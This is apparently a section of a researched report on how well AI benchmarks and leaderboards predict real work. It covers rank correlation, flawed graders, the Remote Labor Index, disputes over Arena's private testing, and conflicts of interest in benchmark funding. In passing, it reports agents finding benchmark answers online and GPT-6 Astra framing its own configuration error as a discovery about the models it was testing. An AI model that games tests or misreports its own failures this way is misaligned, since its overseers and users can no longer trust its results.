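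### Five agents on two sets of tasks

A common way to measure predictive validity is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares positions instead of scores. For *n* agents without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

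Suppose a ranker tests five agents on a benchmark and then on new tasks:

| Agent | Benchmark score | Rank | Score on new tasks | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 | 55% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 68% | 2 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 65% | 3 | 31% | 5 | 4 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 49% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 51% | 5 | 40% | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. A buyer who chose A would get the second-best agent for the new tasks and lose little, but one who chose C, perhaps because it was cheaper, would get the worst. If C's developer had tuned it to the benchmark, one would expect its rank to fall like this.

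Five agents are too few for a firm conclusion. If the second ranking were random, the correlation would still be 0.6 or higher about one time in six. The correlation also doesn't reflect the drop in the average score from 63% to 47%, which matters to a buyer deciding whether to use an agent at all.

### A proposal to rank agents by how well their results transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. Its main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers compared the public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation. For planning, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. For carrying out the work, the correlation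 was −0.13 across 13 entries. With so few entries, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, so the public ranking may have had some predictive value or none.

The proposal would test a ranking under three kinds of change:

- **Held-out tasks:** The ranker sets aside some tasks from the same mix. A ranking that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing it proves little.
- **Different equipment:** The ranker checks whether an order based on, say, chillers also holds for hydraulic pumps.
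- **Altered requests:** The ranker rewords a task, renames the equipment, shifts the dates or adds irrelevant details. An agent that can really do the task should do equally well.

Each agent would then get a score:

PV = α × average score − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of scores

Instability is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three kinds of change, and spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks. Patel and colleagues have not chosen the weights α, β and γ, which could affect the order a great deal. An agent that came first, first and fourth under the three kinds of change would lose points for instability, while one that came fourth every time would lose none. With a large enough β, the second agent could rank higher overall, although it never did better than the first agent.

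Patel and colleagues say they would give up their position if, for example, the original and new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.85 under two of the three kinds of change. They have not run that experiment. Even if its results supported them, it would show only that ranks transfer poorly from one test to another. Much of their other evidence comes from fourteen unpublished studies in one industry, and they have no data linking ranks to results in real use, such as how often operators override an agent.

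Agents' rankings often transfer to new conditions better than their scores do, as Ndzomga found for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. But how well rankings transfer from one benchmark to another varies widely. Patel and colleagues cite a study of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

### Faulty tasks and graders

A high rank may not predict good work outside the test if the benchmark gives credit for something other than doing the work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and the grader should pass an attempt if and only if it succeeded (outcome validity). The paper's checklist for benchmark designers covers these two conditions and what designers should report.

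Many popular benchmarks fail at least one of the two conditions. Ndzomga cites a 2025 audit that found such failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks, Epoch AI had verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Epoch did not pick these eight at random, so the proportions may not hold for benchmarks in general.

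An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, such as those in HAL's airline test that require no change to the database. These tasks can change how agents rank. Suppose they make up 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Agent X solves 50 of the other 80 but makes an unwanted change in 10 of the 20, so it scores 60%. Agent Y solves only 45 of the 80, but it does nothing when it is unsure, so it passes all 20 and scores 65%. X would have ranked higher if both agents had passed all 20.

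Other tasks have answers that the agent can find, as HAL's team discovered when some agents found copies of the benchmark online. Answers can also become available after a task is written. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. More than half of its tasks involve research on the live web, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for an agent that can look up what happened.

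Graders can also accept wrong work. The stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, rejected many repairs that had passed the original ones. AI judges have a similar weakness. Patel and colleagues report that on a sample of 30 industrial tasks, an AI judge's agreement score was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts. They want every leaderboard to include at least one check that does not depend on an AI judge. In another benchmark, a program that compared agents' actions with a reference solution closely matched people's verdicts on 450 runs, but this method requires a reference solution, which is hard to write for open-ended work.

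*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a test of agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. The test's designers first ran a pilot study and closed the shortcuts it revealed. They kept the final test data from the agents and had a separate agent calculate each score with standard code instead of the tested agent's own. Another agent, whose judgements they had compared with people's, searched the records for attempts to game the evaluation. These measures make it harder to get a high score without doing the work, but they do not ensure that the work resembles what a buyer needs. The designers also had no scores from human researchers to compare with the agents'.

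### Freelance projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers completed through Upwork, an online marketplace. They include product animations, floor plans, music and web applications. The average project took 29 hours, by the freelancers' own estimates, and cost the client about $600. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

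In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index that the Center for AI Safety runs with Scale Labs. Within eight months Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

Part of the early rise came from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By the time the Center tested Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 cost more per token, so it also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

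The Remote Labor Index shows that scores on other tests can be a very poor guide to the level of agents' work. In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the index and 74% on GDPval. Both tests compare AI output with a professional's, but GDPval's tasks are shorter and consist mostly of research and writing. GDPval drew on hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*. Yet that month AI failed every task that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had taken from his own job.

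An automated judge for the index made a similar mistake. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work matched people's, then tried it on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of all the models still correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. A ranker could therefore use such a judge to rank models roughly, but a company that relied on its pass rates would expect two to three times as much acceptable work as it would get.

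Results on the Remote Labor Index also conflict with a common way of forecasting what agents can do. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but success rates on the index stayed level or rose slightly as human time increased. A model that can finish a programming task that takes a person a day may therefore fail at a music transcription task that takes a person an hour.

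The index has limits as a guide to paid work. Judges must assess the results by looking or listening, so it overrepresents design and multimedia projects. An agent gets one written brief and cannot ask the client questions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect progress on such tests to mean that people will delegate more separate tasks to AI, not that AI will replace whole jobs.

### Does the order match the general indexes?

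Among the top models, a high rank does predict good work outside the test. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which each scored roughly 21%. Those two had also tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, at 169 points, and by November Fable 5.2 was one of the top two models on that index. Fable 5.2 also leads Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 65 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

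Three models are not much evidence, because a random order would put the same model first a third of the time. Small gaps on the Remote Labor Index may also be luck. The 2-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects out of 240.

Other tests based on professional work agree less well with the general indexes. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Fable 5.2 second. Safety filters sometimes stopped both models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so SemiAnalysis also published a table without those fields and considers either version defensible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of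 GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs with an AI judge.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied, although GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead on Epoch AI's own index.

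| Test of work | Order on that test | Order on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2 well ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are about level | The same |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4% | These two at the top |
| GDPval-AA | Opus 5.5 ahead of Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 ahead |
| Epoch's work tasks | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra level | GPT-6 Astra ahead |

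General indexes therefore seem to identify the models that do best at professional work, but they are a poor guide to choosing among them. Rankings also vary with the kind of work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index by 2 points, Fable 5.1 led by 3 on software engineering. Speed and cost can outweigh rank too. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, which would rule it out for many uses.

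Ranking first also does not mean that an agent's work is good enough. In Epoch's October test, the two leaders met 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues counted that as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

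In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. None met the standard for an employee. The test is demanding and covers work at one research organisation. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

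### What user approval leaves out

Live sessions avoid some of these faults. Agent Arena's users bring their own tasks, so no answer key can leak, and an agent that does nothing will rarely satisfy them. Agent Arena and the Remote Labor Index also both rank Fable 5.2 above Opus 5.5. But several of Agent Arena's signals depend on what users approve, praise or correct, and users can judge only what they notice.

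One project on the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge would discover only by opening the file. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale, gives the example of a good-looking window design with the wrong dimensions. A client would not pay for it, but a user might approve it and find the mistake weeks later.

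A ranking based on user approval can favour the worse agent if its mistakes are harder to see. Suppose two agents each do 100 jobs. Agent X does 60 correctly, and 30 of its 40 failures look fine. Agent Y does 70 correctly, and only 5 of its 30 failures look fine. If users approve everything that looks fine, X gets 90 approvals and Y gets 75, although Y did more jobs correctly.

A model's pleasant manner may have a similar effect. Kan and colleagues argue that opinions on social media reflect how agreeable a model is to work with more than how capable it is. They note that many users were praising Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came sixth on GDPx with 10.1%, and criticising GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first. SemiAnalysis has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, and social media posts are much weaker evidence than Arena's randomly assigned sessions. Kan and colleagues also suggest that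 most of these users do not work on problems hard enough to show differences between the best models. If that is also true of Arena's visitors, many of their votes could depend on the models' manner.

Arena could measure how well users judge agents' work by having specialists open the files from a random sample of sessions and assess the work without seeing the users' verdicts. A high rank correlation between the specialists' and users' judgements would be good evidence that user approval is an adequate substitute for expert inspection.

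## Do private tests and extra data move a developer up the ranking?

Developers can learn what Arena's visitors tend to ask and which answers they like, even though they cannot study the questions in advance. A developer learns more if it tests many unreleased models on the site and receives more of the conversations. Arena's rules allow every developer to do this, but a few large ones may benefit most.

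Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. It draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, or at Cohere's research lab. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Another author, Sayash Kapoor, belongs to the Princeton group behind HAL. Cohere would benefit from several of the changes the paper recommends, though these ties do not make the findings wrong.

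### Counting the hidden models

Arena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues looked for those models on the site itself. Between January and March 2025 they used a script to collect 5,864 battles, and asked the models what they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes when a model identifies itself, so these questions should not have affected the ratings.

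They attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, which brought its total to 43 in three months. The counts are approximate because models sometimes output the wrong maker's name, and Meta's is probably unusually high because it was about to release Llama 4. Even so, Meta alone may have accounted for about one in seven of the site's tests of unreleased models, since LMArena's *two year celebration* puts the total at just over 300 by the site's second anniversary.

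LMArena did not contest the count of 27 in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but it rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because at least four of Cohere's models were part of the researchers' own experiment, and Cohere had never tested an unreleased model on the site before.

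### How lucky is the best of 27?

Because every rating is partly luck, a developer that tests several variants and releases the one with the highest score will tend to pick a lucky one. If *N* variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of σ, the winner's score will be too high by an average of:

overstatement = σ × m(N)

Here *m(N)* is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With about 1,200 votes, the standard error is 10 points, so the best of 10 equally good variants would score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. An error of 20 points is almost as large as the 22-point gap between the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026.

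The two sides roughly agree on how many points this kind of luck adds. For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 14 points, Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 18, and LMArena's simulation gave 11.

LMArena and the researchers mainly disagreed about a much larger figure. The paper's summary of its findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Both figures assume that the variants differ in quality. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. The objection is fair, since nobody outside LMArena and the developers knows how much real variants differ.

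Luck helps a developer less when its variants share the same errors. On a fixed benchmark, versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that picking the best of 27 such variants benefits from luck as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. On Arena, each variant gets its own votes, so the errors should overlap less.

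Yang and Chen also examined Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed benchmarks. They looked at 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the higher-ranked developer had tested only one model. The top model's lead was significant, and under their main assumptions it would still be significant if the developer had secretly tried 13 variants, but not if the developer had tried 20.

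### What new votes can correct

Arena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Suppose all 27 variants have a true rating of 1,400 and the winner scores 1,420 in its private test. Votes cast after the release are a new sample, so the rating based on them will on average be 1,400. If Arena calculates the public rating from those votes alone, the overstatement disappears. If it pools them with the 1,200 earlier votes, the rating is still 7.5 points too high after 2,000 new votes and almost 2 points too high after 12,000.

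Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers cannot benefit from luck in private tests if the public ranking uses only new votes. Until 2025, Arena announced a model's score once the model had received 2,000 votes since the start of testing, so the first public score could be based on the same votes the developer had used to choose the model.

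Real variants differ in quality, so the next table adds a case in which their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| 27 variants, each measured with a standard error of 10 points | Winner's lead over the average variant in the private test | Lead after many new votes |
|---|---|---|
| All equally good | 20 points | 0 |
| True ratings differ | 45 points | 36 points |

In the second case, new votes remove only 9 of the 45 points. The other 36 reflect a real preference for that variant among Arena's users. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the paper's simulation, argues that helping a developer choose its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues go too far in counting the whole gain as bias. But private testing still favors developers who get more of it. A rival with equally good variants would finish 36 points behind on average if it could test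 only one and had no other way to choose among them.

The gain may also be specific to Arena. A variant may win because visitors like the length or layout of its answers. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Arena's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length (Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). New votes correct for luck, but new visitors will probably have the same tastes, so their votes will keep the variant's rating high.

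A developer can also benefit from luck without private testing, by releasing several nearly identical models. Hays and colleagues simulated this, treating Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ones. They added copies of a model to the public leaderboard and recorded the best rank any copy reached. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. Gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding. Fresh votes do not solve this problem, because the luck is in the public votes themselves.

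### A trial on the real leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted one of Cohere's models, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different code names without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

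LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the interval for the 17-point gap runs from about −13 to +47. But the experiment was about how noise can benefit a developer, and one that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is more likely to be real, because its interval runs from about 4 to 72. Two pairs of models are enough to show that such gains happen, but too few to show how large they usually are.

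### Who receives the data

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question that visitors ask it. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each developer's models took part in to estimate how much data that developer could collect.

| Developers or models | Estimated share of the data |
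|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena objected that the share of the data reported for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and said the correct share for open models was 40.9%. This dispute is mostly about labels, because the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%. These groups contain 124 of the 243 models, just over half, so the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

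Arena also shows some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Luck inflates these figures because each is the highest of many small daily samples, but it cannot explain a tenfold difference. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible policy for a free service, but it gives the leading developers the most data to help them stay ahead.

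Testing more variants also brings in more data. The researchers' own share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Old prompts are useful because visitors reuse some of them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January 2025. LMArena (2025) lists removing duplicates among the most frequent prompts as one of its safeguards, which should reduce this advantage.

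### What the figure of 112% means

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same amount of time, but with different shares of Arena data. Each version answered 500 questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena had built from its visitors' prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the answers were better than those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The three versions also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

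| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the MMLU score did not improve. This is good evidence that Arena data can make a small model much better at Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

The experiment does not show how many places a developer would gain on Arena. LMArena pointed out that it used an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues defend the experiment by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's ranking. But training that raises a model's score on one may not raise its score on the other by as much, even if the two are highly correlated across many models.

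They also call their estimate conservative, because they used far less Arena data than large developers have. But a developer that already has plenty may gain little from more, since the table shows that the first 30% of Arena data added 19.2 of the 26.4 points and the next 40% added only 7.2.

According to The Decoder, Arena's team replied on X that it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers to satisfy millions of people. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the leaderboard should measure. Training on the preferences of Arena's visitors is a legitimate way to improve if the leaderboard measures how much they like a model, but the rank will mislead a buyer who reads it as a measure of general ability.

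### Llama 4

The clearest case of tuning came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. Meta had customised a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental to appeal to human voters. That version ranked very high on Arena, but Meta released a different one for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected of developers.

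Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules. Meta acknowledged the optimisation, and the downloadable version did much worse, according to The Decoder.

More votes would not have exposed this problem, because as long as Arena tested the customised version, new voters would have kept confirming its rating. The remedy was a rule that the ranked model must be the one people can get.

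### How Arena's rules changed

LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. LMArena issued a new version in May 2025, a month after the criticism, and Arena issued another in April 2026.

| Subject | 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several variants | The rules on unreleased models do not mention them | Open to all developers, within the site's capacity | The same |
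| Scores after private tests | Public after 2,000 votes, including votes from before release | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, but only if more than 10 models were in private tests at once | "Preliminary" until "enough" new votes, after any private test |
| How often models appear | The same rate for all models, as Singh and colleagues describe the December 2024 rules | New models get five times the basic weight, and the top ten get three times | Roughly equal for released models, with more for new and leading ones |
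| Data for developers | Ratings and up to 20% of the votes | The same, plus early access on request to data with their models' answers | Conversation data from private tests, with no stated limit |
| Data for the public | Occasional releases | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction" of the data |

The rule on preliminary scores improved most. The May 2025 version would have missed a developer that tested ten variants. On 18 September 2025, Arena extended the preliminary label to every model that had been tested anonymously. The later rule is broader but less precise, because it no longer specifies a number of votes. Arena also has not stated in its policy whether it drops the earlier votes once it has enough new ones.

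The current rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. The ranked configuration could still differ from the one customers get, because the April 2026 rules let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Another version of Arena's policy omits that permission.

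LMArena's rules on public data became weaker. In 2025 it promised enough data for anyone to reproduce the leaderboard, whereas a fraction of the data may not be enough to do that. The earlier rules are also hard to reconstruct. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* still describes a site with 800,000 votes, as in 2024, but it also contains clauses from the summer of 2025, including the permission to test several variants. A reader could easily conclude that this permission had been public from the start.

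### Complaints that Arena has met and those that remain

Arena now publishes a list of retired models, addressing the complaint that models disappear without notice. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open models disappeared, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Removing models can distort the ratings if visitors' questions change over time, because a removed model's old battles still count but no longer reflect what people ask.

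Arena has not accepted the paper's two main demands. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time per developer, and the publication of every score. Arena still sets no fixed limit, and a developer can still withdraw a variant and keep its score private. The company says it publishes results only for models the public can use. That is a reason to leave withdrawn variants out of the ranking, but not to hide how many there were. Willison asked for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores, which would inform readers without ranking those variants.

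The phrase "within the site's capacity" leaves another gap, because Arena has published no rule for deciding whose models it tests when it cannot test them all. Such a rule matters more now that many of the developers asking for tests are also Arena's customers. The April 2026 policy requires only that 20% of battles involve two released models, so up to 80% of the battles volunteers judge can include unreleased models chosen at Arena's discretion.

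Public copies of the same model would need a different remedy. Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had placed above it. A developer with two identical copies would have to guess which would score higher by chance, so the second copy would bring almost no benefit. In their simulations, the method also made the whole ranking more accurate, even when developers misjudged their own models. But a developer might rank its models falsely to protect one it cares about, such as the one it hopes will lead the table of open-weight models.

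Arena could settle much of the argument over private tests with records it should already have. For each ranked model it would need to publish:

- how many variants the developer tested, and the score and number of votes for each;
- one rating from the votes before release and another from the votes after it;
- the exact version and system prompt in each test;
- the number of conversations that the developer received.

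If luck in private tests matters, ratings should fall after release, and fall further for developers that tried more variants. With a standard error of 10 points, the average drop would be about 15 points if the developer tested 10 equally good variants and zero if it tested only one. Yang and Chen would also have developers prove that they fixed their list of variants before seeing any results, because a developer can easily understate the number it declares.

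The effect of extra data is harder to isolate. The leading developers receive more data partly because they lead, so a correlation between data and rank would be weak evidence that data raises rank. Arena could offer extra conversations to a random half of the developers that want them and compare how the two groups' ratings change. The same records for Agent Arena would also be useful, because all the studies here concern other leaderboards.

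## Does the source of a ranker's money change its findings?

Researchers could use Arena's records to measure how much private tests and extra data help a developer. The effect of money would be harder to detect, because a ranker could favour a customer it wants to keep while still following its own published rules. It might repeat that customer's failed runs more readily, or drop a benchmark on which the customer's model does badly. Several AI rankers take money from developers they rank, but no study appears to have isolated the effect of payment on the results. The best measurements of this effect come from pollution audits and bond ratings, where researchers could compare similar judgements that were paid for in different ways.

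### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch may test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

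Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was involved. Epoch later published the terms and accepted that it should have told contributors more.

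OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the figure but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, as it explained in a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

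When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the earlier version of the benchmark and Epoch used 290, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap between this result and OpenAI's higher figure runs from about 8 to 22 points, so luck cannot explain it. Epoch suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing time or an easier selection of problems. ARC Prize had tested o3 before its release and confirmed that the public version was a different model with less computing power, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's result.

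The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI misused its access. It is also some evidence against OpenAI's money having made Epoch lenient, since Epoch published a score less than half the one OpenAI had advertised. The clearer fault was in disclosure, because when OpenAI announced its 25%, readers had no way of knowing that the company owned the test.

Epoch can use the 50 held-back solutions to check whether a model was trained on the others, since such a model should do worse on these 50 problems. If a model that has seen none of the solutions would solve 40% of both the 250 other problems and these 50, luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to 15 points between its two scores. A single test would therefore reveal only a large advantage. Epoch could detect a smaller one by checking whether the gap is consistently wider for OpenAI's models than for other developers' models.

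Epoch AI negotiated better terms for its next mathematics benchmark, a set of unsolved problems that it launched in July 2026. Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* states who owns the benchmark and who can buy access.

| | FrontierMath, original problems | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI, for the problems it commissioned | Epoch |
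| OpenAI's access | Problems and most solutions | Verifiers, which it bought |
| Can rivals get the same access? | No | Yes, if they pay |
| When Epoch disclosed the terms | After the benchmark's launch | At launch |

OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A verifier does not contain the answers, but it could help a developer because it can check every attempt a model produces. Epoch does not give models a percentage score on the open problems, so there is less of a ranking to distort.

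The older benchmark remains in use, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that scores rose and the order of the models stayed broadly similar. Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. A developer that helps pay for corrections could benefit from the auditors' choice of problems to examine, so the small change in order is reassuring.

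### Epoch's other work for developers

In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and gave Epoch computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. Grok 4 scored 2% on the 48 hardest private problems. Technical errors interrupted eight attempts, and Epoch sent them to the grader as they stood, which usually resulted in a zero. Epoch did follow xAI's advice on the maximum length of each output. This one poor score shows that payment does not guarantee a good one, but it cannot reveal a bias of a few points.

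Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some Google DeepMind safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI states this in the index's overview and adds that it has full rights over the index. Its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes the project as a collaboration with Google DeepMind researchers.

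This disclosure is much better than the early disclosure for FrontierMath, because a reader who looks up how the index works will find the funder's name. Any favouritism would more likely enter through the choice of benchmarks than through the formula, which treats every developer's scores the same way. Google's models were not at the top of the index in November 2026, which is only weak evidence against bias because a biased index could also move a model from fifth place to third.

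Grants pay for most of Epoch AI's work. Its *Funders* page reports that the philanthropy Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what they paid, so outsiders cannot calculate how much income it would lose if one of them ended its partnership. Before accepting a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry whose progress it measures.

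### Scale AI and Design Arena

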